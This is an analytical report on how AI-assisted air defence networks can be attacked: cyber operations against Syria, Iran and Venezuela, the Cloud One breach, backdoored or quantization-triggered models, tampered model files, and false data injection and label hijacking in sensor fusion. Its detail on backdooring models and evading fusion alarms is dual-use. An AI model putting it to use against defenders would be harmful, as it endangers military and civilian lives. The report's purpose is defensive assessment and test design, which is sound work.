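The result for the team that can only fly aircraft matters most. If that team fails while the others succeed, preventing poisoning is largely a matter of vetting people and suppliers, which militaries already know how to do, if imperfectly. If it succeeds, signed records and trusted staff will not be enough, because the defenders themselves will have collected, labelled and approved the poisoned data.

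## Does AI make air defence networks easier to break into?

American officials credit hackers with helping to blind air defences in three operations between June 2025 and February 2026, and unnamed analysts described an Israeli raid in 2007 in similar terms. None of the main accounts mentions an AI component in the defences, so intruders evidently don't need one. AI could still make their work easier, because it adds software, suppliers and data links to a network and helps people find flaws in any kind of software.

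### The Israeli strike on Syria in 2007

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria and flew home. They were F-15s and F-16s, which are not stealth aircraft, yet by the Israeli account Syria did not launch a single air defence missile. Israel formally took responsibility for the bombing in March 2018, according to *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre. That admission did not confirm any hacking. Three years after the raid, the Jerusalem Post noted that Israel had never confirmed using electronic warfare or breaking into a network.

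The story of the hacking comes from unnamed sources. A month after the raid, ABC News' *Israel used electronic attack in air strike against Syrian mystery target* (2007) cited retired officers and people in the American aerospace industry, who indicated that Israel had used something like Suter, an American program for attacking the networks behind air defence radars. Suter's operators locate enemy antennas precisely and beam data into them, which can include false targets. The first version let operators see what the enemy's radar crews saw, the second let them take over the sensors and turn the sensors away from approaching aircraft, and the third reached the links to missile launchers.

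*Israel Shows Electronic Prowess* (Fulghum, Wall and Butler, 2007) gave a more detailed version. American intelligence analysts said that the Israelis hit one radar site near the Turkish border with electronic attack and precision bombs, and that the entire Syrian radar system went off the air almost immediately. They believed the Israelis had entered the network both from the air and through links between computers. But they also mentioned brute-force jamming, and thought Syria had made itself vulnerable by centralising its defences and relying on dedicated radio links. A retired officer added that Syria had kept the reactor so secret that too few air defences protected it.

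The New Yorker (2012) gave a simpler explanation, that Israel blinded the defences with "standard electronic scrambling tools". Jamming, bombs, a break-in and thin defences could each partly explain Syria's lack of response, and the public evidence can't separate them. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008) described a further theory, pure conjecture by bloggers, that someone had built a hidden backdoor into the radar's commercial chips.

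### Iran and Venezuela in 2025 and 2026

The evidence is better for the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, publicly praised Cyber Command, the US military's cyber force, for supporting the bombers. The command later said on the record that it was proud of its part. Neither Caine nor the command explained what the cyber force had done. Unnamed officials told The Record, for *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026), that operators attacked a separate military system connected to the sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan, and that this helped prevent Iran from firing surface-to-air missiles at American aircraft.

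Public statements about Venezuela are vaguer. When American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, Caine said Cyber Command and others had layered "different effects" to open a path for the helicopters. President Trump suggested that cyber operators had helped cut the capital's power and interfere with air defence radar, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026). In September the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, credited cyber operations with producing the intelligence that led to Maduro, as Matishak (2026) reported in *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*. His statement confirms spying, but not that cyber operators disabled any radar.

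Hacking was only one of the tools used in the Venezuela raid. Radio Santa Fe's *Fuerza Espacial de EE.UU revela las armas utilizadas en Venezuela* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the US Space Force used electromagnetic warfare systems to create a protective "bubble" for the raid, and that crews also took such systems abroad for operations against Iran. A radar screen blanked by jamming can look much like one blanked by a break-in.

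One account of the Venezuelan raid mentions AI, but on the attacker's side. *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (Martinez, 2026) relays a White House correspondent's post about a court ruling, which reportedly confirmed that the operation involved Anthropic's model Claude. What the model did remains undisclosed, so the evidence doesn't support the title's claim that AI played a key role.

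Caine was most explicit about the opening of the Iran war on 28 February 2026. He said that space and cyber operations had disrupted communications and sensor networks and left Iran unable "to see, coordinate or respond effectively" (Matishak, *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*). This is official confirmation of the disruption, but Caine had an interest in presenting it favourably. He did not identify the networks or say how much of the disruption came from hacking.

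The effect of a cyberattack may not last long. Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, writes that Iran shut down its internet about four hours into the attack. He doubts that this was only a response to hacking, but argues that a successful cyber campaign gives the victim a reason to disconnect, which limits how long the campaign remains useful. *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes a similar pattern in Venezuela and Ukraine, where cyber effects mattered most at the start. A few hours is still plenty for a raid. In June 2025, American forces hit all three Iranian sites in less than half an hour.

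All of these defenders were weaker than their attackers. Erica Lonergan, a former director of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up, told The Record that she would not generalise from Iran and Venezuela to a conflict with China.

### Why attackers go round the strongest point

The officials who described the 2025 operation said that American operators attacked an "aim point" rather than breaking into the military systems at the fortified sites, which would have been harder. An aim point is a mapped node on a network, such as a router, a server or some other peripheral device. The officials would not say which kind this one was.

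An indirect attack can work because an air defence system needs many parts to work at once. A radar may be in perfect order and a launcher loaded, but if the device that carries tracks between them fails, the crew has nothing to shoot at. The best-protected computer in the system then makes no difference. Suppose the defence depends on n parts, any one of which would stop it by failing, and an attacker has a probability q of being able to disable each. If the probabilities are independent, the chance that the attacker can disable at least one is

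1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The same formula gives an auditor's chance of finding a poisoned example. If a network has 20 parts and an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of breaking into each, the chance of breaking into at least one is 33 per cent. Adding five equally secure parts raises it to 40 per cent. Real parts are not independent, since several may come from one supplier and share a flaw, but the calculation shows why engineers worry about every addition to a network.

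Suppliers offer another indirect route, because a launcher disconnected from the internet still depends on the companies that maintain it. In 2019 a US cyberattack allegedly took the computers behind Iranian missile launchers offline. RUSI's *Control, Alt, Influence*, an openly speculative paper on what the United States could do in Iran, cites a view that outsiders could probably reach such systems only physically or through third parties in the supply chain.

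AI affects how vulnerable an air defence network is if it adds parts the defence can't work without, or new suppliers. If the crew can keep operating when the classifier stops, the classifier doesn't count as another point of failure in the formula, but it may still give an intruder a way into the rest of the network.

### What a trained model brings with it

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) divides the technology around a model into five parts. Smith and Ingram work at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their paper covers AI systems in general, and the table applies the five parts to air defence.

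| Part | Job in an air defence system | What an intruder might do |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Stores the classifier's parameters | Alter it, copy it or hide a malicious program in it |
| Data | Supplies recordings for training and retraining | Poison or steal the recordings |
| Software libraries | Run the model and connect it to other programs | Exploit a flaw or supply a false version |
| Run-time environment | Lets the model run on a battery's own computer | Tamper with the model as engineers convert it |
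| Specialised chips | Do the calculations quickly enough | Extract the model or corrupt its results |

Smith and Ingram mainly argue that attacking these parts by ordinary means is often more practical than calculating an adversarial input. An intruder who can edit the classifier's output doesn't need to design a reflector that works at a distance, in rain and as the angle changes. Their argument applies only if the attacker already has access to the system. It therefore supports Raff's view that enemies choose the easiest method, but it doesn't show how hard it is to get into a missile battery.

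Attackers have already targeted the civilian software that many developers use. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. A common file format let a model carry a program that ran when someone opened the file, and people were still finding such models a year later. In late 2022 somebody published a malicious package under the name of a component that PyTorch, a widely used AI library, relies on. Some developers' computers installed the false version, which collected usernames and files.

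The PyTorch incident shows that an intruder can get into a developer's computer through an AI library, and a developer of military software may have access to much more valuable things than usernames. Smith and Ingram think attackers are moving from conventional goals towards manipulating what a model does. The incident isn't an example of that shift, because the thieves used AI software as a new way to steal ordinary data.

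Supporting old AI models can keep vulnerable code in use. Smith and Ingram describe a library whose developers fixed a flaw but kept the vulnerable code so that the library could still load older files. Armed forces keep equipment for decades, so they have more reason than most users to want this compatibility.

Converting a model for use in the field can also make earlier test results unreliable. Engineers often round a model's parameters to less precise numbers so that it runs on a small computer in a truck or missile. Researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after this rounding. A buyer who tests the full-precision model could approve it and then field a rounded version with a working backdoor. Testing therefore has to cover the exact file that the air defence battery will run.

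The update channel may be the most important entry point that AI adds. Smith and Ingram warn that attackers can exploit an insecure update process, and a trained model needs updates more often than most military software because the enemy keeps changing its drones. If a battery receives a new model every month instead of new software once a year, the defender has to protect twelve deliveries a year instead of one. All batteries may also receive the same file, so a single compromised update could reach every site.

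None of this measures air defence networks. Smith and Ingram surveyed known weaknesses and tested no military system. Much of the risk comes from how engineers connect the AI model. A radar classifier that runs on an isolated computer and receives a file by hand twice a year adds far less exposure than one that depends on a distant cloud and a continuous data link.

### Altered and stolen models

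An intruder who can change a deployed model's file can create a backdoor without poisoning any training data. Smith and Ingram cite research in which simple changes to a face recognition model's parameters made it fail only on chosen people. The equivalent in air defence would be a classifier that identifies every type of drone correctly except one. Safeguards on the training data would not prevent this, because the model would have been sound when it left the developer.

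The intruder may prefer to slow the model down or make it produce false alarms, both of which Smith and Ingram list among the goals that access makes possible. An object flying at 500 kilometres per hour covers about 1.4 kilometres in ten seconds, so a classifier that returns its result ten seconds late could make the crew miss a chance to fire. The crew might also blame the delay on a busy night rather than an attack.

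Changes to the model file should be fairly easy to detect. Each time the battery's computer starts, it can calculate a cryptographic hash of the model and compare the result with a value signed by the developer. But an intruder who controls the computer may be able to fake the comparison, so a separate device should do the checking. The hash also covers only the model file, so it won't reveal changes to the program that prepares radar data for the model or the one that displays its answer.

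Theft of a model is harder to notice because the original stays in place. A stolen copy gives the enemy white-box knowledge, meaning knowledge of the model's internal workings, although in RAND's experiment with small photographs, keeping the model secret protected it only a little. Theft of a radar classifier might do more harm, because an enemy would find it harder to build an imitation.

With a copy of the model, the enemy's engineers can also try thousands of simulated shapes and signals in private, then fly only the most promising. They would still have to show that these work in real conditions. The defender can replace the model, but has to learn of the theft first.

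### The Cloud One breach

On 27 November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had breached Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), the report as carried by The Straits Times, says the intrusion was discovered within the previous month or so, during work to upgrade the system. Reuters relied on five unnamed sources and could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they stole anything.

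The Pentagon had not confirmed the breach by 3 December. Bernstein (2026) reported in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* that Ryan McArthur, a senior official in the Pentagon's information office, declined to comment on the breach but complained that the reporting drew on "leaked information that shouldn’t have gone out". His remark is some evidence that a breach occurred, but it confirms none of the details.

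Cloud One is relevant because it hosts Cloud-Based Command and Control, which collects air defence radar and other data from across North America. The U.S. Air Force's *ABMS moves forward on cloud-based C2* describes how the system fuses more than 750 radar feeds in a single display and helps operators create "machine-generated courses of action". The Western Air Defense Sector's *WADS rolls out new cloud-based command and control system* adds that the system uses AI and machine learning to help decision-makers follow events. The sector, which defends the western United States, has tested the system in simulated and live missions.

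This is the closest publicly known case to an intrusion into AI-assisted air defence. One source told Reuters that the hackers used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, the part of a cloud from which administrators start, stop and configure the programs running on it. The source compared the control plane to a universal remote. However, no source said that the intruders had touched the air defence program, and nobody has publicly linked the vulnerability to AI software.

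The Air Force started Cloud One in 2017 to bring its computing together, including pay, personnel records and logistics, so AI is not the reason the platform exists. AI does strengthen the case for moving air defence there, because a model that compares hundreds of radar feeds needs the data in one place and enough computing power to process it. The old command system also had weaknesses, and no public comparison shows whether it or its replacement is easier to break into.

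Because the platform is shared, a single break-in could reveal more. Cloud One also hosts a system that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations. An intruder who could read both programs might learn what the defenders can see, what munitions they have and where those munitions are.

Reuters's sources said the Air Force responded to the breach by blocking updates to programs already on the platform, which left staff unable to install fixes just as the technology industry disclosed a new batch of serious vulnerabilities. The same restriction could leave a classifier out of date while the enemy changed its drones.

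### Zero trust and network segmentation

In older networks, a user or program that got inside could often reach a great deal without further checks. Under zero trust, all users, devices and programs, even those already inside the network, must prove their identity for each request and receive only the access their job requires.

Network segmentation divides the network into zones and controls what can pass between them. In a battery, the classifier might have its own zone, where it can only receive radar returns and send out labels. An intruder who exploited a flaw in the classifier's software could then falsify labels but not give orders to the launcher. An engineer checking the classifier's accuracy could read its results but not replace the model file. New models would enter through a single gateway, after a signature check and approval by two people.

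The benefit of multiple barriers depends on how independent they are. If an intruder has a 30 per cent chance of passing each of three independent barriers, the chance of passing all three is 2.7 per cent. If one administrator's account controls all three, stealing that account is enough, and the chance could return to 30 per cent. The reported access to Cloud One's control plane is worrying because administrators can change the rules for such barriers there.

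Cloud One uses a zero trust design, according to Bernstein, and in 2023 its leaders claimed a "100% success rate" in repelling attacks. John Kindervag, who devised the zero trust model, told Bernstein that many people treat it as a checklist rather than a strategy. Without referring to Cloud One, he said that when a system described as zero trust fails, some part of its policy has failed. He may be right, but if every breach is blamed on poor application of the model, no breach can count as evidence against the model. Buyers would learn more by asking how far an intruder can get after the first barrier fails.

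Air defence also makes strict separation difficult. Tracks have to cross from the radar's zone to the command post's within seconds, so an intruder who controls the radar can send false tracks along a permitted route. If a battery relies on a distant server to confirm each user's identity, jamming the link could lock out the crew. The battery therefore needs a local way to check identities, which must also be protected.

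### What the Pentagon's testers found

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), lists cyberattack among the five main challenges for American missile defence in its 2025 fiscal year assessment, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*. It did the same the year before. The system includes Patriot and other interceptors, radars on land and at sea, satellites, and the command network that joins them. DOT&E found that the system has an "extensive cyber-attack surface", meaning many places where an attacker could try to get in, and that nobody has rigorously tested this across the whole system under realistic conditions.

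Testers examined some of the parts. In October 2024 they assessed a long-range radar and the command network's software. In July 2025 they assessed a transportable radar and the early warning radar at Fylingdales in England, where they considered threats from insiders and people close to the site. Some of this work was cooperative, with testers looking for weaknesses alongside the system's staff, and some was adversarial, with testers imitating an enemy. DOT&E itself observed only the first of the three assessments.

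Testing one radar at a time can show whether an intruder can get into it, but not whether losing that radar, or receiving bad data from it, would cause the whole defence to miss a missile. The unnamed officials' account of June 2025 describes such an attack, on a connected device rather than the protected system. DOT&E wants tests that involve several elements at once, the soldiers who operate them, and accurate computer models of how those elements perform.

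The Missile Defense Agency has struggled to run such tests at the planned scale. DOT&E attributes this to delays in other tests, unavailable equipment, and the agency's decision that some elements were untestable in their current configuration. The agency also stopped funding a detailed simulation of the whole system in fiscal year 2024 and did not resume funding in 2025. DOT&E considers such a tool essential for a full assessment.

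These findings concern missile defence in general, not AI specifically. They matter to the AI question because they show that there is no baseline measurement of how far an attacker can get in the present system. Without one, nobody can say how much a new classifier would add to the risk. DOT&E recommends finishing cyber tests before new software reaches the troops, which will be harder if the software includes a model that changes every month.

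### AI as a tool for attackers and defenders

Attackers can use AI to break into a network even if the network itself uses no AI. In March 2026 Uren reviewed reports from several security companies and concluded that attackers were using AI to carry out familiar techniques faster. One of the companies, CrowdStrike, found that intruders took about half an hour on average to move from their first foothold to another part of the victim's network, compared with 48 minutes a year earlier and almost 100 minutes in 2021. Uren attributes only part of this trend to AI. The figures come from ordinary organisations, and a military network may be harder to move through, but an intruder moving at that speed would already have spread before a defender who needs an hour to notice could respond.

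Defenders can use the same tools. Uren also cites an analysis of Chinese procurement documents, which found that China's military is using AI to detect intrusions and to improve its own cyber operations. A developer can use a model to search new radar software for flaws before delivery, with full access to the code, while an enemy may have to work from stolen files or captured equipment. This gives the defender an advantage in software that is not yet in service.

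Suppose an attacker and a defender find the same flaw on the same day in software already in the field. The attacker can exploit it as soon as an attack works, but the defender has to write a repair, check that it doesn't disrupt the radar, and install it at every site. If that takes 90 days, using AI to find flaws faster doesn't shorten that time unless AI also speeds up the repair. AI is therefore most dangerous to an air defence force that updates slowly, even if that force doesn't use AI itself.

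Uren's view that attackers were doing nothing new may already be out of date. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain encryption and signature methods that internet security depends on. These flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so they were there from the start. The companies did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

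Air defence relies on encryption to keep the data on its links secret and on digital signatures to prove that an update came from the developer. An enemy who could forge a signature could send a battery a false model that passed every check of its origin. But without knowing the algorithm, outsiders can't tell whether any military link or update system is affected. The companies support the US government's call for a faster move to the new standards and plan to complete their own move by mid-2027. Armed forces with old radios and missiles may need longer.

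Replacing the cryptography would not stop an intruder with a stolen administrator's account, because the system would encrypt and sign the intruder's commands like anyone else's.

### Evidence that AI had enlarged the risk

The clearest evidence that AI makes these networks easier to break into would be an intrusion that investigators traced to a part the network had only because of AI, such as a model file, an AI library or a link that feeds data to a model. The Cloud One investigators may already know whether the vulnerable software was such a part. Publishing that, even without naming the product, would be more useful than another list of possible weaknesses.

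An exercise could test whether AI makes air defence networks easier to break into. The organisers would build three versions of the same command post. One would use conventional software, one would add a trained model on an isolated local computer, and one would run the model in a cloud with regular updates. Teams of testers, some with AI tools and some without, would then attack each version, with the same time and information.

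Counting successful break-ins would not be enough to compare the two versions, because it would take too many attempts. If the true success rate were 40 per cent against the conventional version and 60 per cent against the cloud version, the organisers would need about 97 independent attempts on each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. DOT&E's assessment lists only three cyber assessments for the whole American missile defence system in one year.

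The organisers should therefore record each step of every attack, check whether each flaw would remain without the model, and measure how many more simulated missiles got through as a result. If the successful attacks mostly used model files, AI libraries and update channels, AI would have increased the risk. If they used routers, stolen passwords and maintenance laptops that all three versions shared, removing the model would help little. If the attacks succeeded only against the cloud version, the defender could keep the classifier and move it to a computer at the battery.

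## Does combining sensors stop false data or spread it?

An attacker who fools one radar, or breaks into the computer that forwards its data, corrupts one source among many. Sensor fusion can limit the damage because the other sensors still report correctly, but it can also spread the error to command posts whose own sensors are working perfectly. Experiments have produced both results. Fusion works well when an attacker hides an object from one sensor while others can still detect it, but poorly when a trusted source reports a false object or position that no other sensor can check.

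RAND's researchers were cautiously hopeful about fusion because an attacker has to deceive several kinds of sensor at once. The false reports would also have to agree on where the object is, how fast it is moving and when each sensor saw it. But units that share a picture also share its errors, so on a network like IBCS, a battery could fire at something that exists only in another unit's data.

### How far one false position moves the track

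Suppose two sensors measure the position of the same drone and their errors are independent. Let σ be the standard deviation of a sensor's error, roughly its typical size. The usual method gives each sensor a weight proportional to one over its variance, σ²:

wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σⱼ²)

If two sensors have errors of 50 m and 100 m, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The fused position has an error of about 45 m, which is smaller than either sensor's error alone.

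Suppose an attacker shifts the better sensor's reports by 300 m. The fused position moves by 0.8 × 300 = 240 m. The same shift in the poorer sensor would move it by only 60 m. In both cases, the fused position is more accurate than the corrupted sensor alone but less accurate than the uncorrupted one. Fusion helps least when the attacker corrupts the better sensor, which the defender has most reason to trust.

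The software can check for false data by comparing the two reports. Their difference should have a spread of √(50² + 100²), or about 112 m. A 300 m shift is 2.7 times that, so without random errors it would trigger an alarm set at 2.5 times the spread but not one set at 3 times. Random measurement errors can widen or narrow the gap, so on a single comparison the first alarm would catch the shift about 57 per cent of the time and the second about 38 per cent.

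Lowering the alarm setting from 3 to 2.5 modestly reduces the hidden error in the fused position but causes nearly five times as many false alarms. If the errors follow a normal distribution, sensors that have not been tampered with set off the alarm in 0.27 per cent of comparisons at 3 and in 1.2 per cent at 2.5. A command post that follows 100 drones and compares the sensors every five seconds makes 1,200 comparisons a minute, so it would get about three false alarms a minute at the higher setting and about 15 at the lower one. The largest shift that typically stays below the alarm falls from 335 to 280 m at the lower setting, which reduces the hidden error from 268 to 224 m.

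Averaging several comparisons works better. Averaging four reduces the expected spread to 56 m, and either alarm would then catch a steady 300 m shift about 99 per cent of the time. But four comparisons take 15 seconds, in which a drone flying at 500 km/h covers about 2 km. Averaging also does not remove the error from a slightly misaligned radar, so engineers have to measure and correct such offsets first.

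A disagreement alarm has two larger weaknesses. It shows that the sensors disagree but not which one is wrong, and software that responds by favouring the more accurate sensor will sometimes favour the corrupted one. The alarm also fails if both sensors' reported positions shift together. If both move by 300 m, the gap between them looks normal and the fused position moves by the full 300 m. An attacker may be able to cause this with a single deception, since falsifying a satellite navigation signal can cause errors in two radars that both take their location from it.

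The network can also make one source look like two. If station A sends a track to stations B and C, and B passes it on to C, then C may count the same report twice. If C treats the copies as independent, it will calculate an error of 35 m for data that is only accurate to 50 m, and a second source will seem to confirm a false track. Engineers who design distributed networks call this problem a rumour. They have methods to prevent the double counting, but these do not stop false reports.

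### False data in a tracking filter

A track carries its history with it, so the harm also depends on how long the false reports continue. Most conventional trackers use a Kalman filter, which corrects each predicted position by a share W of the gap between it and the new measurement. In a simplified filter that follows only position, one false shift of size b leaves an error after m further honest updates of

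(1 − W)ᵐ · W · b

If W is 0.5 and b is the 240 m from the example above, one false report moves the track by 120 m, and correct reports then reduce the error to 60, 30 and 15 m. If the false reports continue, the error grows to 180 and 210 m and settles near 240 m. *A Study Of Optimal False Information Injection Attack On Dynamic State Estimation* (Lu and Niu, 2017) gives the general version, which includes speed and any number of sensors. The false reports don't change the filter's estimate of its own accuracy, which is based on the expected sensor errors and not on the reports themselves, so a corrupted track can look as precise as a sound one.

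*A State Estimation and Malicious Attack Game in Multi-Sensor Dynamic Systems* (Lu and Niu, 2015) treats the problem as a game in which a defender chooses which of three sensors to use and an attacker chooses which to corrupt. The table shows the total squared error in position and speed for some of their choices.

| Sensors in use | Most accurate sensor corrupted | Least accurate sensor corrupted |
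|---|---|---|
| Most accurate one alone | 25.4 | 4.7 |
| The other two | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| All three | 10.2 | 3.9 |

Using all three sensors cut the error by 60 per cent compared with relying on the corrupted one alone. Leaving out the corrupted sensor would have halved the error again, but the defender doesn't know which one it is. The best policy was to choose at random, using all three sensors 60 per cent of the time and only the two less accurate ones 40 per cent of the time. An attacker who coordinated the same total distortion across all three sensors raised the error from 10.2 to 13.4, so consistent deception does more harm, though it is harder to arrange.

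The defender has no alarm for false data in either paper. Some of the 2017 simulations injected errors about 32 times as large as the better sensor's own, and comparing the sensors would usually expose errors that large at once. The injected error in the 2015 game was only about three times the best sensor's own. An alarm set at 2.5 that compared the two most accurate sensors would have caught it in roughly a quarter of comparisons.

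Ghods and Doostmohammadian (2026), in *Resilient Consensus-Based Target Tracking under False Data Injection Attacks in Multi-Agent Networks*, add a detector to a simulated network of stations that track one moving target and exchange estimates with their neighbours. Each station compares a new measurement with the position its track predicts and discards the measurement if the gap is too large. When false data reached half the stations, the detector reduced the mean squared error by about 65 per cent. It reliably caught medium and large injections, but some small ones just below the alarm level got through and continued to distort the estimate.

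In this method, each station checks its own measurements, which helps against a false signal but not against an intruder who controls the station's software and can switch the check off. The method also assumes the target flies at a nearly constant speed and direction, so a drone that turns sharply could look like false data. A cruise missile that changes course on its final approach might set off the detector just when defenders most need the measurement.

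### False tracks and stolen identities

The software also has to decide which detection belongs to which object, and false data can disrupt that decision. In *SpoofTrackBench*, Le and Le (2025) simulated drone flights and three kinds of false radar data: detections that drift slowly away from the real drone, ghosts with no drone behind them, and mirror images of real flight paths. They fed these to two tracking programs. One, which they call GNN, matches each detection to the nearest track. The other, JPDA, divides each detection among several possible tracks according to probability. The table shows how far the tracks were from the drones' true positions.

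| False data | GNN | JPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting detections | 77.1 m | 66.1 m |
| Ghosts | 66.3 m | 77.1 m |
| Mirror images | 72.1 m | 75.4 m |

The pattern makes sense because JPDA averages ghosts into the track, while a nearest-match rule can ignore a ghost if a real detection is closer. But the benchmark has flaws that make it a weak basis for choosing between the two. Le and Le use "GNN" for both "global nearest neighbour", a conventional method, and "graph neural network", a trained model, so it is unclear which one the column describes. They print an overall average of 76.2 m, although the six results average 72.3 m. The results table also has no row for clean data, so it doesn't show how much of the error the attacks caused. The benchmark does suggest that neither program was clearly better against all three kinds of false data.

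A false track can do more damage by taking over a real object's identity. Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2026), in *Label Hijacking in Track Consensus-Based Distributed Multi-Target Tracking*, studied networks in which each station builds its own tracks and shares them. The stations treat two tracks as the same object if they are close enough, and agree on one label for it. In the simulated attack, an attacker controls the communications of one of three stations and sends a false track that stays close to a real object until it shares the object's label. While the real object is in a gap that no uncompromised sensor covers, the false track moves away and keeps the label. It then moves close to a different object, which takes on the label.

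In air defence, a label such as "friendly" could pass in this way from an airliner to an armed drone, even if no sensor misidentified anything and the classifier were perfect. Calatrava and colleagues tested a smooth version of the attack and a crude one in which the false track jumped an impossible distance. Both succeeded because the matching method compares distances but doesn't check whether an object could have moved that way. Over 100 simulated runs, both versions made tracking less accurate, but the published statistics don't include how often the label moved to the wrong object.

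The attack depends on gaps in coverage and on stations lacking information about what the others can detect. Low-flying drones create such gaps whenever they pass behind a hill. A check on speed and acceleration would stop the crude version but not the smooth one. Identifying each object again after every gap would be a better safeguard, though it would add some delay. The false track also made the network count too many objects in the smooth version and briefly too few in the crude one, which might help a defender detect the attack.

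A defender who stops trusting a track still has to find the object. Adhikari, Chaulagain and Subbarao (2026), in *Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization*, warn that a single compromised member can corrupt a shared estimate and send a group of mobile sensors after a target that isn't there. Their method excludes all data from members that the software judges to be compromised, then draws a circle around the target's last trusted position. The circle grows at the target's top speed, and the remaining sensors search inside it. If the target is a fast drone, the circle soon becomes too large to search, so the method works only if the defender notices the attack quickly. Their simulation used four sensors and assumed that two were immune to attack and that the detector never flagged an uncompromised sensor, neither of which a real battery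 could count on.

### MATE and the value of a second view

In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) propose the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator (MATE), which keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for each station and each tracked object. Each station reports the objects it sees and the area it can see, allowing for obstructions. A central computer merges the reports and works out what each station should have seen. If a station sees an object where others do, its score and the object's score rise. If it reports an object that others should see but don't, or misses one that it should see, the scores fall. Evidence from stations with higher trust scores counts for more.

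The score is α/(α + β), where α counts evidence in favour and β evidence against. A station that starts with one of each has a score of 0.5, and after eight confirmations its score is 9/10, or 0.9. Four contradictions would then lower it to 9/14, or 0.64. MATE can give contradictions extra weight so that a station loses trust faster than it gains it. If each contradiction counts three times, the score falls to 9/22, or 0.41. The computer then reduces a distrusted station's influence on the position of each track, and flags or removes distrusted tracks.

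Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in simulated city traffic, with four vehicles or roadside units that carried lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They tuned it on randomly generated attacks and then ran three detailed cases. The error score combined mistakes in position with penalties for missing or extra objects.

| Attack | Effect on the shared picture without MATE | Result with MATE |
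|---|---|---|
| One unit reports stationary false objects | Error rises | Removes 94% of the added error |
| Two units report moving false objects | Error rises sharply | Removes 76% on average |
| One unit hides two real objects | Little change | Identifies the unit as untrustworthy |

The case with hidden objects is the best evidence here that fusion protects against manipulated data. The other units could still see the missing objects, so the shared picture hardly changed even without MATE. False objects did get through, because ordinary fusion has to accept an object that only one unit reports, or it would lose every real object that the others can't see. It is therefore easier for an enemy to make the defender waste interceptors on false objects than to hide a drone from a well-covered network.

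MATE depends on overlapping views. Four lidar units around one road junction provide many, but a line of radars may not, especially near the ground. If only one radar detected a real drone behind a ridge, the central computer could not easily tell its report from an invented track, because MATE would have no evidence either way. Its designers acknowledge this limit and warn that several compromised units could confirm one another's false objects. They did not test a unit that falsely reports what it can see. In air defence, a station that falsely reported a clear view of an empty sky could make an uncompromised radar's warning look suspicious.

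### When the fusion is itself a trained model

The attacks described so far work against sensor fusion that uses conventional mathematics. MATE's simulated vehicles used a trained model to pick out objects, but the software that merged their reports did not need one. In a learned fusion model, training determines how much each sensor counts, and the balance can change from moment to moment. An engineer can calculate the worst case from the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the earlier example, but with a learned model has to disturb each sensor in turn and measure the effect.

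In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine a car's camera and radar, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances. They altered recorded data from one sensor and left the other untouched. Strong motion blur in the camera image cut the accuracy of both detection models by about 25 per cent. Mild blur raised one model's distance error by 251 per cent and the other two models' by 37 to 104 per cent, although all of them still had unaltered radar data.

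Tampering with the radar had much less effect. Deleting 70 per cent of the radar points cut detection accuracy by less than 3 per cent. Adding false points equal to half the original number cut it by 2 per cent in one model and 7 per cent in the other. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small effect largely to the models' reliance on the camera. The models find objects in the image first and then discard most radar points that don't match. A model that uses its radar so little resists false radar data but also gets little help from the radar when the camera fails.

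An air defence model might rely mainly on radar instead, and false radar data could then do the most damage. The experiment can't show which sensor a military model would rely on, but the same method could easily be used to test one. Blur is also a crude disturbance, not designed to mislead these models, so an input crafted to do so might cause more harm.

Other experiments suggest that an attacker may not have to deceive each sensor separately. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes 3D-printed objects that fooled a car's camera and lidar at the same time, and a later study that used a single object against camera, lidar and radar. Because the sensors detect the same object, one carefully chosen shape can affect more than one of them. A drone is harder to shape this way because it has to fly, but the number of sensors alone is still a poor measure of safety.

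The survey also describes an attack that changes only the timing of data. Delaying a car's lidar data by one frame reduced a fusion model's detection accuracy by 88.5 per cent, because the model combined data from two different moments. Conventional fusion also depends on trustworthy time stamps. If a radar's reports arrive two seconds late and the software treats them as current, a drone flying at 500 kilometres per hour appears 278 metres behind its true position, an error nearly as large as the false shift in the earlier example.

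Researchers have paid less attention to fusion than to single sensors. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving vehicles, finds that attacks exploiting the fusion process remain relatively unexplored. The results from cars are a good reason to test military fusion models, but they are weak evidence of how such models would perform.

### A test with recorded raids

Testers could answer much of this question at a reasonable cost by using recorded data. During an exercise, an air force would save the raw data from every radar and camera, along with flight logs that show where each aircraft and drone really was. Testers could then corrupt a copy of the data from one source and replay the exercise through the fusion software as often as they liked. They would repeat this with two sources that contain the same false information, with delayed data, and with a station that misreports what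 it can detect.

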